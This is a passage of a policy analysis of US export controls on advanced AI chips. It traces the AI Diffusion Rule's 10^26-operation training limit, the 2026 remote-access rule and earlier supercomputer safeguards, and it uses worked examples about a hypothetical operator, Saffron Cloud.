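The military and intelligence uses BIS listed included planning and logistics, radar, electronic warfare, signals intelligence and mass surveillance. BIS cited the US intelligence community's February 2024 threat assessment, which reported that China was pursuing AI for surveillance and for "intelligent weapons platforms". Actor-based conditions, which start with who is asking for the computing power, are a reasonable response to this danger because whether a better radar threatens or helps the United States depends on who has it. Such conditions can fail if a customer hides its owner or works through a front company.

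The conditions did much less to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, which can happen no matter who trained the model. The part 744 ban would prohibit a customer from designing a pathogen on Saffron's chips, but not from training a model that later helps someone else design one, unless the people involved knew of that use. Cyberweapons are covered even less, because none of the weapons bans in the table specifically addresses them.

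The conditions did offer some protection against this second danger. Good security makes it harder for criminals or spies to steal a dangerous model from Saffron's servers, whoever trained it. BIS might also have learned of a very large run from the reports. But BIS wanted approved data centers to be useful. It described AI that adapts lessons to individual students and helps doctors monitor patients remotely, and a strict limit on every customer could have hindered such work.

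The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could leave the Dutch run to European regulators, but its five sample conditions gave it no clear way to deal with a dangerous model if those regulators failed to act. Because these conditions were only examples, BIS was free to write a limit for all customers into Saffron's letter. In January 2025, it instead put a limit on training into the regulation itself.

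## The training limit in the January 2025 version

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated buyers differently depending on their home country. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain, Ireland and Taiwan, could generally receive chips in any of those countries without a licence application. The strict rules for Macau and Country Group D:5 did not change. Buyers from everywhere else, including Brazil, India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced quotas. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

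### Universal and National status

BIS split the Data Center VEU into Universal and National status. Universal status was for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a favoured country. One authorization let them build data centers anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, as long as they told BIS about each new site 180 days before the first shipment. National status was open to companies from anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but each authorization covered only one country. Saffron Cloud, with its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, could apply only for National status and would have needed a second authorization to open a data center in Dublin.

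In 2024, BIS had planned to set conditions individually in each authorization letter. In the January 2025 version, it published a standard set as Supplement No. 10 to part 748, so anyone could read what an approved operator had promised. The amended section 748.15, reprinted in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), committed BIS to adding no further requirements when it approved a Universal applicant. BIS kept the right to require more of National applicants, depending on the country.

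To be eligible under the supplement, national applicants also needed their government to have an arrangement with the United States, although section 748.15 says only that BIS "may" seek assurances. If either government withdrew from the arrangement, the company could lose its status.

BIS relaxed one demand by narrowing the ban on Chinese equipment to advanced chips, advanced networking gear and products on a Federal Communications Commission blacklist. The ban no longer covered Saffron's ordinary Chinese power supplies.

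### The ceilings on chips

BIS limited where Universal holders could place the computing power that they, their parents and their subsidiaries owned. They could place no more than 25 percent of it outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of it in the United States. A US company with a million H100s could therefore put 250,000 outside the favoured countries, but only 70,000 of those in the Emirates. Because the limits were percentages of the total, the company could place more chips there if it bought more for its US data centers.

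National holders had fixed ceilings for each company in each country. The H100 figures below use the TPP of about 15,800 calculated earlier. The last column shows how long a run of 10^26 operations would take on all of those chips at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Period | Ceiling (million TPP) | Approximate H100s | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 73 days |
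| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 49 days |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 | 37 days |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 24 days |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 17 days |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 13 days |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 11 days |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 | 9 days |

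These limits apply to the total a company may have installed, not to what it may add each quarter. BIS set them to keep National holders about 12 months behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Even the lowest limit allowed enough chips to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under three months, so BIS needed a separate limit on training to prevent such runs.

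Operators without VEU status shared a much smaller quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would apply a presumption of approval to ordinary licence applications only until a country's total reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, over the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Chips for VEU holders did not count towards this total (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). A large operator therefore had a strong reason to seek VEU status and accept its conditions.

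### Which models the limit covered

BIS defined the models by adding an entry, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of models that took at least 10^26 operations to train. Weights are a trained model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. The entry was mainly meant to control exports of the weights. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications to send them to companies from outside the favoured countries.

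The count of operations includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, but excludes collecting and preparing data. BIS's worked example for a simple network explains the six in the earlier rule of thumb. For each piece of training data, producing an output takes two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes four more per parameter.

Some computing done elsewhere also counted toward the limit. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that model used to generate the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on Saffron's chips, a fifth of them to train on unpublished text from its own private model, which took 5 × 10^25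 operations to train. The new model's total is more than 1.1 × 10^26 operations, of which Saffron's chips performed 6 × 10^25.

BIS exempted published weights. A company could also train published weights further, using up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, without bringing the new weights under 4E091. (In the preamble, BIS gave this figure as 2 × 10^25.) The allowance would grow once open models became advanced enough.

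The 10^26 threshold could also rise, because BIS excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the best published methods, to match the most capable open model. BIS argued that nobody would have a reason to steal a closed model if a better one was available to everyone.

BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time. It judged that, for now, the benefits of open weights to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. The exemption treats all nationalities alike but fits poorly with the worry that advanced models could help amateurs build weapons, since an amateur can download published weights. It is also unclear how BIS would have treated a developer who planned to publish a model after training it. The weights are not public during training, so the training limit seems to apply, yet BIS ended the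 supplement by saying that nothing in it should prevent "intentional publication".

### Paragraph 7

The training limit itself is paragraph 7 of the supplement, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* was still reprinting in August 2026. Without permission from BIS, an approved operator could not train a 4E091 model, "in whole or in part", in either of two situations:

- at a location outside the favoured countries
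- as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning on rented machines, for a company with its headquarters outside the favoured countries

When Saffron rents out machines, the customer does the training, but BIS evidently treated this as training by the operator, because otherwise the second half of the limit would cover nothing. The words "in whole or in part" kept a customer from doing most of a training run in Dublin and the rest in Abu Dhabi. The limit also applied to the operator's parents and subsidiaries, so Saffron could not avoid it by setting up a new company.

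Operators could fine-tune a 4E091 model anywhere, and for anyone, if they used no more than 25 percent of the operations that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the allowance was 2.5 × 10^25, or about 73 days on 10,000 H100s. Because the allowance was a percentage, it grew with the model. An operator could use 10^26 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 4 × 10^26, but needed permission to train a new model from scratch with the same 10^26.

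Inference was exempt from the limit, whether operators rented out chips for it or let customers use a model over the internet. BIS said it would prohibit these services only if "equivalent restrictions are put in place for U.S.-based computing resources", but it made no similar commitment about training.

The promise was weaker than it may appear, because BIS could have withdrawn it by amending the regulation. It also covered only how the rules abroad compared with those in the United States. If the United States had barred domestic data centers from providing inference to Chinese companies, BIS could have imposed the same actor-based ban abroad without breaking the promise.

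Paragraph 8 also limited the inference Saffron could offer. It let an approved operator store 4E091 weights outside the favoured countries only in a facility that a company from one of those countries owned or operated. Because running a model requires having its weights on the machines, Saffron could rent out chips in Abu Dhabi for inference on smaller or open models, but not on the most advanced closed ones. An American company with a data center there could offer both.

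### The same run for a Japanese and a Brazilian company

Suppose Saffron has National status in both Ireland and the Emirates. A Japanese company and a Brazilian company each want to rent its Dublin data center to train the same new model with 10^26 operations, using the same chips, data, and safety precautions. Saffron may accept the Japanese order, but it needs permission from BIS for the Brazilian one.

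| Training run | Japanese customer | Brazilian customer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in Dublin | Allowed | Needs permission |
| 10^26 operations in Abu Dhabi | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| 9 × 10^25 operations at either site | Allowed | Allowed |

Whether paragraph 7 applies depends on the amount of training. If it applies, the result depends on where the customer is headquartered and where the chips are. The paragraph fails the neutrality test for chips in Dublin, because changing only the customer's headquarters changes the result.

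BIS's training limit applied to every customer of certain data centers. In Abu Dhabi, for example, it covered Japanese, Brazilian and American customers alike. The burden was still unequal, because a Japanese company could move its training run to Dublin or Tokyo, while a Brazilian company needed permission to rent from an approved operator in any location. BIS gave no criteria for granting permission, but its presumption against allowing exports of model weights controlled under ECCN 4E091 to such companies suggests that it would rarely have approved a request.

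Operators in favoured countries that bought chips without VEU status had to make a similar promise before their first delivery. They certified that they would not rent the chips to a company from outside those countries to train a 4E091 model. The certification also covered customers whose ultimate parent was from outside those countries, whereas paragraph 7 mentions only the customer's own headquarters. A British subsidiary of the Brazilian company might therefore have been able to rent chips for such training from Saffron in Dublin, but not from an Irish competitor without VEU status.

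Paragraph 7 made no exception for an operator's sites inside the United States, so a condition on foreign data centers could have restricted a company's conduct at home. Read literally, it would have barred an American cloud company with Universal status from renting machines in Texas to the Brazilian company for this run, even though the cloud company needed no export licence for those machines. BIS may not have intended this, since it told US cloud companies in general only to treat such a customer as a warning sign and ask whether it planned to export the model.

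### What every customer had to accept

Paragraph 9 required the operator to ensure that nobody used the chips for activities that enable human rights abuses or the repression of democracy. BIS gave censorship, arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, and abusive collection of genetic data as examples. The rule applied regardless of where the user was headquartered, so it covered a police force from a favoured country as well as one from elsewhere. It would have been hard to apply. Saffron can count operations, but deciding whether a customer's surveillance is arbitrary requires a legal and political judgment.

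The same paragraph repeated the ban on activities described in part 744. It also set an actor-based rule barring support for military and intelligence bodies from Macau and Country Group D:5.

Operators had to log how customers used their machines, monitor their own compliance, tell BIS about any breach and keep their records for five years. But BIS dropped part of the routine reporting it had required in 2024. The amended six-monthly report covered the chips, their arrival dates and, for National holders only, the names of current customers. It no longer covered what each customer did with its computing power, which was the information most likely to reveal a large training run. To detect breaches of the new training limit, BIS would have had to rely on operators to report them or on its own inspections.

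### The security duties

The 2024 rule had let each operator propose its own level of protection. BIS now required security consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest of the three main levels the US government sets for cloud services that handle its unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either roving guards around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

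BIS also required operators to store the weights of 4E091 models on devices that no other organization used, and to cap the rate at which data could leave through any connection to them. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface designed for a task such as inference. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in six months at about 127 kilobytes per second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

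The operator had to vet staff who could enter the data center without an escort. It had to exclude anyone who had worked for a government, army or intelligence service in Macau or a D:5 country, or for an organization on the Entity List. People who had worked for ordinary companies from those places needed extra checks. These rules were considerably stricter than the 2024 examples, which had depended on a person's present employer. A Chinese engineer who had once worked for a city government in China could not have had unescorted access, however long ago she left.

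BIS gave operators until 15 January 2026 to meet the standards for site security, model weights and staff, eight months after the deadline for the rest of the rule.

### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because it considered training compute a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. Models below that level were already available around the world, so BIS thought controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS acknowledged that better measures than compute might appear and said it would consider them.

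BIS gave another kind of reason for treating countries differently. It said the favoured countries had measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and companies there were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. For other countries, BIS wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread. The need for time would apply equally to a Japanese company's new model, yet BIS did not require developers from favoured countries to test a model or wait before training it.

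The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, criticized most of this structure. It complained that BIS had issued the rule without formally consulting the industry, and that India and Luxembourg had the same quota. It also doubted that BIS had the staff to enforce such a complicated system. It argued that fixed limits would soon be out of date, because the TPP of some members' products had nearly quadrupled within two years. It also warned that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. A training limit attached to American chips would not constrain a developer who can do without them.

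The association also predicted a "global oligopoly" of large cloud companies, and Universal status did favour big companies from a few countries. The association's claim that one such company could use up a whole country's quota is less convincing, because chips for Universal holders did not count towards the quota. A large company could have used up the quota only by buying under ordinary licences.

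On the day BIS announced the rule, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about restrictions on some EU members, and argued that the EU was no security risk to the United States. BIS had favoured only 10 of the 27 members. The association similarly complained that the rule left out NATO allies, naming Poland and Czechia. Comparing BIS's list with NATO's 32 members gives 19 excluded allies, though the association put the number at more than twenty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 public comments on the rule.

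### How close paragraph 7 came to a neutral limit

Paragraph 7 shows that an export agency can write a training threshold into a data center's conditions, define what counts towards it and apply it to many operators through one published text. BIS never enforced the rule, so it did not test whether such a limit works. No operator had to measure a customer's training run against 10^26 operations, and no customer had a chance to dispute the count.

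To make the limit neutral between countries, BIS would have had to delete the references to location and headquarters. Approved operators would then have needed permission for every customer's training run above the threshold. BIS would also have had to publish neutral criteria for granting permission, since otherwise it could have approved every Japanese request and refused every Brazilian one.

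The deletion would have required an American company with Universal status to get permission to train its own most advanced models in the United States, because the limit bound an operator's whole corporate group. BIS had justified the rule partly as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI, so it had little reason to impose that requirement on American developers.

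## Conditions set by individual licences and by the 2026 remote-access rule

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The quotas and the training limit never took effect, but foreign data centers still did not have unrestricted access to American chips. Saffron Cloud's suppliers still needed licences to ship H100s to Abu Dhabi, and BIS could attach conditions to each licence. In November 2026, BIS amended the regulations to include a condition on renting out computing power. This condition also binds operators that never asked BIS for an authorization.

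### Eighteen months on paper

A US agency can announce that it will stop enforcing a regulation, but it generally has to publish an amendment to repeal it. BIS took 18 months to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, which stayed in the official code until then. In May 2026, BIS's *Part 748* still explained how developers could ask whether a model fell outside entry 4E091, the control on model weights. The standards for Universal and National validated end-user status were still in the code in August, according to CustomsMobile.

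The delay caused confusion because BIS had mixed new requirements with older ones in the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster write that it was unclear which parts remained valid where the rule had codified or reinforced earlier guidance. For instance, some exporters were unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries still applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS issued its guidance of 31 May 2026 to clear up this confusion.

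BIS tried to replace the rule sooner. It sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March.

BIS replaced the 2024 Data Center VEU with Universal and National VEU statuses, then declined to enforce the rule that created those statuses. For an operator like Saffron, the practical route to new chips was therefore an individual licence.

### Licences for Gulf projects

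Several large projects in the Gulf took that route. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licences under the Biden administration to bring the equivalent of 21,500 A100s to the United Arab Emirates. In September 2025, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which Microsoft planned to install as newer GB300 chips. The A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, has a TPP of about 5,000, so the two approvals come to roughly 409 million TPP, or 25,800 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, that much computing power could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 113 days.

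Later in November, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and to Humain, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. A GB300 performs 16-bit calculations about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so either company could complete the same run in about five weeks.

Under paragraph 7 of the January 2025 standards, an approved operator would have needed permission for such a run in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. It is unknown whether G42 and Humain need permission. The department said only that they had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (quoted by Morgan Lewis). These requirements could be anything from guards and inventories to a report on every large training run.

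This secrecy is normal for individual licences. Under BIS's general rules, the Commerce Department keeps information about licence applications confidential unless the Secretary or an Under Secretary approves its release. The conditions in a 2024 Data Center VEU letter would not have appeared on the public list either, but anyone could read the January 2025 standards. G42's competitors have no similar document to consult, nor do foreign governments that want to know whether the United States treats their companies equally.

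The applicant also differs. Saffron could apply for VEU status itself, but only a person in the United States may apply for a licence to export goods from there, so a chip seller or its agent usually has to do it. The applicant must disclose the parties to the transaction, and BIS treats a licence obtained without that disclosure as void. Disclosure helps BIS find a hidden buyer, but it helps less with a tenant who signs up two years after the seller's transaction is over.

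### H200 chips for customers in China

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a new licence policy for some chips bound for China. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The best known is Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. BIS reviews applications case by case only if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

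An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips and confirm that their performance matches the application. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the laboratory may test a sample from each batch, and that no company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country may control the laboratory. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States.

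Other conditions concern the people who use the chips, including those who only rent them remotely. The company that receives the chips must check its customers' identities and prevent unauthorized remote access. Morgan Lewis writes that the screening is aimed particularly at organizations on US prohibited lists and those with ties to foreign militaries. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent is located, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. PolicyRisk also mentions limits on the transfer of model weights.

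BIS used licences to control rentals of computing power ten months before it issued a general rule on rentals. It requires Chinese cloud companies to screen their tenants as a condition of getting H200s, although it did not treat renting out computing power as an export when it set this condition.

None of these conditions limits the size of a training run. The volume cap applies to a seller's total shipments, and one developer could end up with a large share of them. With 100,000 H200s, a Chinese company could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

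BIS kept its presumption of denial for companies from D:5 countries and Macau that operate elsewhere. As a result, an application to export H200s to a company in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, but an application to export them to the same company's subsidiary in Dublin will probably be refused.

### Why renting out computing power was not an export

The law firm Wiley explains BIS's older position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS understood an export as something that leaves the country, such as a machine, a downloaded program or controlled technical information. When a foreign customer used software hosted on a US server over the internet, BIS saw no export, provided that the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. BIS applied similar reasoning to hardware in its 2009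 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing. A customer who rents chips through the cloud receives the results of the calculations, and the chips stay where they are.

BIS issues such advisory opinions to answer companies' questions, and they interpret the regulations without changing them. BIS could still amend the regulations, but some lawmakers doubted that its legal powers covered remote access at all. Their bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, passed the House of Representatives and would give BIS explicit authority over foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as an attempt to close a perceived "cloud loophole".

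In November 2026, without relying on the bill, BIS regulated what the chips are used for rather than the customer's act of logging in. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips that it knows will supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. For chips already abroad, BIS relied on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A server that stays in Abu Dhabi can therefore be "transferred" when Saffron starts using it for a different purpose.

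Wiley concludes that the rule significantly narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it. A Chinese company can still rent small amounts of computing power abroad without anyone needing a licence under the new control.

The legality of earlier rentals is more contentious. The rule includes assertions by BIS about whether past deployments that served Chinese companies remotely were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". Operators can argue that they relied on two published opinions. BIS could answer that those opinions covered the service of providing computing power, and that shipping a chip for a prohibited purpose was always a separate matter. The operators seem to have the better case where the customer was an ordinary business, since BIS had to write a new control to cover such rentals.

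### The remote-access rule, step by step

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. BIS published it under its own name but said in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it (BIS, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

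Suppose a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company wants to rent H100s from Saffron. To find out whether anyone needs a licence, Saffron has to consider the hardware, the customer, the amount of computing power and the purpose.

The control covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers place next to the processor. BIS does not allow exporters to disregard a small share of American content in a foreign-made product, as they often can under other controls. A server that a Taiwanese company builds around Nvidia chips is therefore covered even if the chips are a small share of its value.

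The control applies if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, so the subsidiary's Singapore address makes no difference. The control also covers direct or indirect access "to or for" such a company, so Saffron can't avoid it by renting the machines to a Dutch reseller it knows is acting for the Chinese parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to look into direct and indirect ownership.

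A licence is necessary only above 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 758 H100s. Saffron counts the chips in one data center plus those in any "linked" data centers, meaning ones networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If Saffron's sites in Abu Dhabi and Dubai are linked, 400 chips in each count as 800.

BIS's descriptions don't make clear whether computing power is added together across customers. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a country of concern, and in another to power for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from Saffron, each would be far below the threshold, but their combined total would exceed it. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as important subjects for public comments, which BIS is accepting until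 19 January 2027.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, because BIS judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The table applies these tests to Saffron, assuming that it has no other customers from Macau or D:5 countries.

| Rental | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| Chinese-owned company, 700 H100s in Abu Dhabi | No, 11.1 million TPP |
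| Chinese-owned company, 800 H100s in Abu Dhabi | Yes, 12.7 million TPP |
| Chinese-owned company, 400 H100s at each of two linked sites | Yes |
| Chinese-owned company, 400 H100s at each of two unlinked sites | No |
| Chinese-owned company, 800 H100s for a commercial recommender system | No |
| Dutch company acting for a Chinese one, 800 H100s | Yes |
| Dutch company acting for itself, 10,000 H100s | No |

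When Saffron buys new chips for the Chinese-owned company, its supplier needs the licence if it has "knowledge" of the planned use, in BIS's wide sense of the word, at the time of shipment. If Saffron already has the chips and takes on the customer later, the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs the licence, even if that party took no part in the original purchase. An operator in Dubai that bought Saffron's servers second-hand would need one too.

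BIS reviews applications case by case, so the control is not a ban. A data center already supplying more than the threshold before 19 November 2026 has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says a data center that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". As with the revocation of VEU status, this threat matters most to operators that are still expanding. Goods already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

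BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. It could add the people and companies involved to the Entity List.

### A threshold on capacity

Because the threshold measures capacity, it takes no account of how long a customer uses the chips.

If a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s for a single day, Saffron needs a licence. At 40 percent of their peak speed, the chips perform about 3.4 × 10^23 operations. If another Chinese company rents 750 H100s for a year, no licence is necessary, although at the same percentage of peak speed those chips perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, more than 27 times as many. A company that stays just under the licence threshold would need about 386 days to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, and more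 than ten years to reach 10^26.

The threshold should therefore be fairly effective at keeping Chinese companies from training the largest models in any one foreign data center. It is less effective against a company that spreads its work across several unlinked data centers. Training a single model across unlinked sites is harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but running a finished model for many users is easy to divide among them.

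BIS deliberately covered inference as well as training by choosing a level of computing power that can serve for "training or running" advanced models. In January 2025, it had promised not to prohibit inference services abroad without equivalent restrictions in the United States. The 2026 control covers inference for Chinese companies, but BIS based it on exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. A data center in Texas that buys its chips from an American seller makes none of these, so it can apparently offer the same service without a licence. BIS has rescinded the rule that contained the promise, but a Malaysian operator that loses a Chinese customer to an American competitor may still find the difference hard to accept.

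### Licences for five more countries

BIS also now requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

No licence is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the parties meet a reporting requirement. According to an investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), the reports are monthly and the first were due on 1 December 2026.

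Two neighbouring data centers in Malaysia can thus face different rules. An American cloud company can receive 10,000 H100s after its supplier agrees to report the shipment, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor needs a licence for the same chips. Gayed welcomes this as an advantage for American companies. BIS might argue that it can supervise a company more easily if the parent is within reach of American courts. That is a reasonable response to the risk that chips will disappear, but it is irrelevant to how tenants use them.

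The exemption covers only the licence for the destination. The worldwide control on remote access still applies, so the American company would need a licence to rent 800 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company for training.

### Does the Data Center VEU still exist?

In November 2026, BIS amended ten parts of the EAR, including Part 748, which contained the Data Center VEU rules. BIS said it was rescinding the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule created Universal and National status, so both have almost certainly been removed. Even if they remain, the training limit no longer has a definition of the models it covers, because BIS deleted entry 4E091.

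It remains unconfirmed whether BIS restored the Data Center VEU of October 2024 or removed data centers from section 748.15 altogether. The word "rescind" is not enough to tell, because BIS replaced the 2024 text in January 2025 and would have to write the old wording back into the code to restore it.

Gayed says that BIS removed the "Data Center VEU framework" from section 748.15, but elsewhere in the same article he says that it erased the program's "cap structure". These claims differ, because a program can continue without its caps. Morrison Foerster says that BIS removed "most" of the AI Diffusion Rule. The remaining parts it names are a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made advanced chips, neither of which concerns data centers.

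BIS's web page *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* describes the 2024 text, with both General and Data Center status, as "the current regulation". The page gives its last update as 1 November 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule, so it is not evidence of what BIS did in 2026.

If BIS restored the 2024 version of the program, Saffron can again seek one approval for all its suppliers, and so can data centers in Malaysia or Brazil, where exporters now need licences. Approved operators would also be subject to the new limit on serving Chinese companies, because the 2024 text barred them from using their chips for activities described in part 744, where BIS placed the remote-access control. If BIS removed the program, each supplier has to apply for its own licences, and the terms will probably stay confidential.

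### Customers and activities

The 2024 authorization and the later controls differ most in whom they bind. The conditions of the Data Center VEU could bind only operators that sought approval. The remote-access rule also binds operators that never sought it, because it applies to the chips in every foreign country and under every later owner. BIS can therefore now control large rentals to Chinese companies without a promise from the operator.

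The two are much closer in what they regulate.

| Source of the conditions | What depends on the customer or buyer | What depends on the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU, 2024 | Access bans and a cap on computing power for entities of concern | Weapons bans in part 744 |
| Gulf licences, 2025 | Not public | Not public |
| H200 policy, January 2026 | Screening of remote users, and lists of users from certain countries | Existing bans on certain end uses |
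| Remote-access control, November 2026 | Location of the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent | Exception for commercial recommender systems |
| Licences for five countries, November 2026 | Exemption for buyers with US headquarters | Nothing specific |

The 2026 control closely resembles the cap on computing power that BIS gave as a sample condition in 2024. BIS added a number, a unit and a method for counting linked sites, and applied the control to everyone who holds the chips abroad. It also replaced the vague "countries of concern" with Macau and the D:5 countries.

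The exception for recommender systems is the clearest activity-based element in the new control. Saffron needs no licence to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer that uses them to recommend shoes, but it does need one if the retailer switches the same chips to training a language model. To apply the exception, Saffron has to know what its customer is running, and a large social media company may well use one cluster for both.

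Even with the exception, the control treats countries differently, because the activity matters only if the customer fails the headquarters test. If a Dutch company rents the same 2,000 chips, Saffron needs no licence for either job and has no reason under section 744.24 to ask which one the company is running.

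## How earlier export conditions were kept and checked

In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States sold supercomputers to some countries on condition that security staff inspect the programs and log the jobs. From 2007, it let trusted factories in China buy controlled equipment without individual licences if they accepted limits on its use and agreed to inspections. Records from both arrangements show what inspectors could and could not check. The evidence on AI chips abroad comes mostly from news reports and prosecutions.

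### A Cray for the monsoon

In the mid-1980s, India wanted supercomputers from the American company Cray Research to forecast the monsoon, but the same machines could help design nuclear weapons. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, negotiators were deadlocked for a year before reaching a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. The US government approved a sale the following October, but only after India settled for a weaker model, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The machine went to NCMRWF, a government weather centre, which dedicated it in March 1989. It had one processor and about 32 megabytes of memory.

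*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) says that the Cray weather computer stayed under direct American security until 1994. The safeguards seem to have kept some people out. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) retells a Times of India story about defence engineers who wanted to use the computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles but did not get access.

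Cray's officials cited the story as proof that safeguards worked, but they had an interest in saying so because they had been trying to sell India a second machine. The Indian newspaper, however, presented it as a complaint about American "highhandedness", so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how strict the controls were. The engineers had apparently been open about what they wanted to compute, so the episode is much weaker evidence that the safeguards would have caught a missile calculation disguised as a weather forecast.

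### Inspecting programs and rationing processor time

The Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002) published the fullest list of safeguards in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The list has 36 conditions, from which the agency could choose when it issued a licence. Several required the site's staff to review the computations.

A user began in a restricted mode for writing and testing programs. Before a program could use the machine's full resources, the site's security staff and the exporter's representatives had to certify that it matched the approved uses. The user then needed another approval to change it. The operating system also recorded how each certified job behaved, which could have helped staff notice if a supposed weather program was doing something else.

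Staff had to read the usage logs every day and keep them for at least a year. If necessary, they could inspect any program, stop a run in progress and examine its output. At a university, a panel of experts from the departments that shared the machine would review every request, set limits for each project and report each month on any run that exceeded them.

The licence could also set a monthly quota of processor time. Staff could not approve requests above the quota without written permission from the Bureau of Export Administration. This condition comes closest to a limit on training compute, because staff could apply it by measuring processor time, without judging what a program was for. But a monthly quota doesn't cap the total, so a user could have completed a very large calculation by spreading it over a year.

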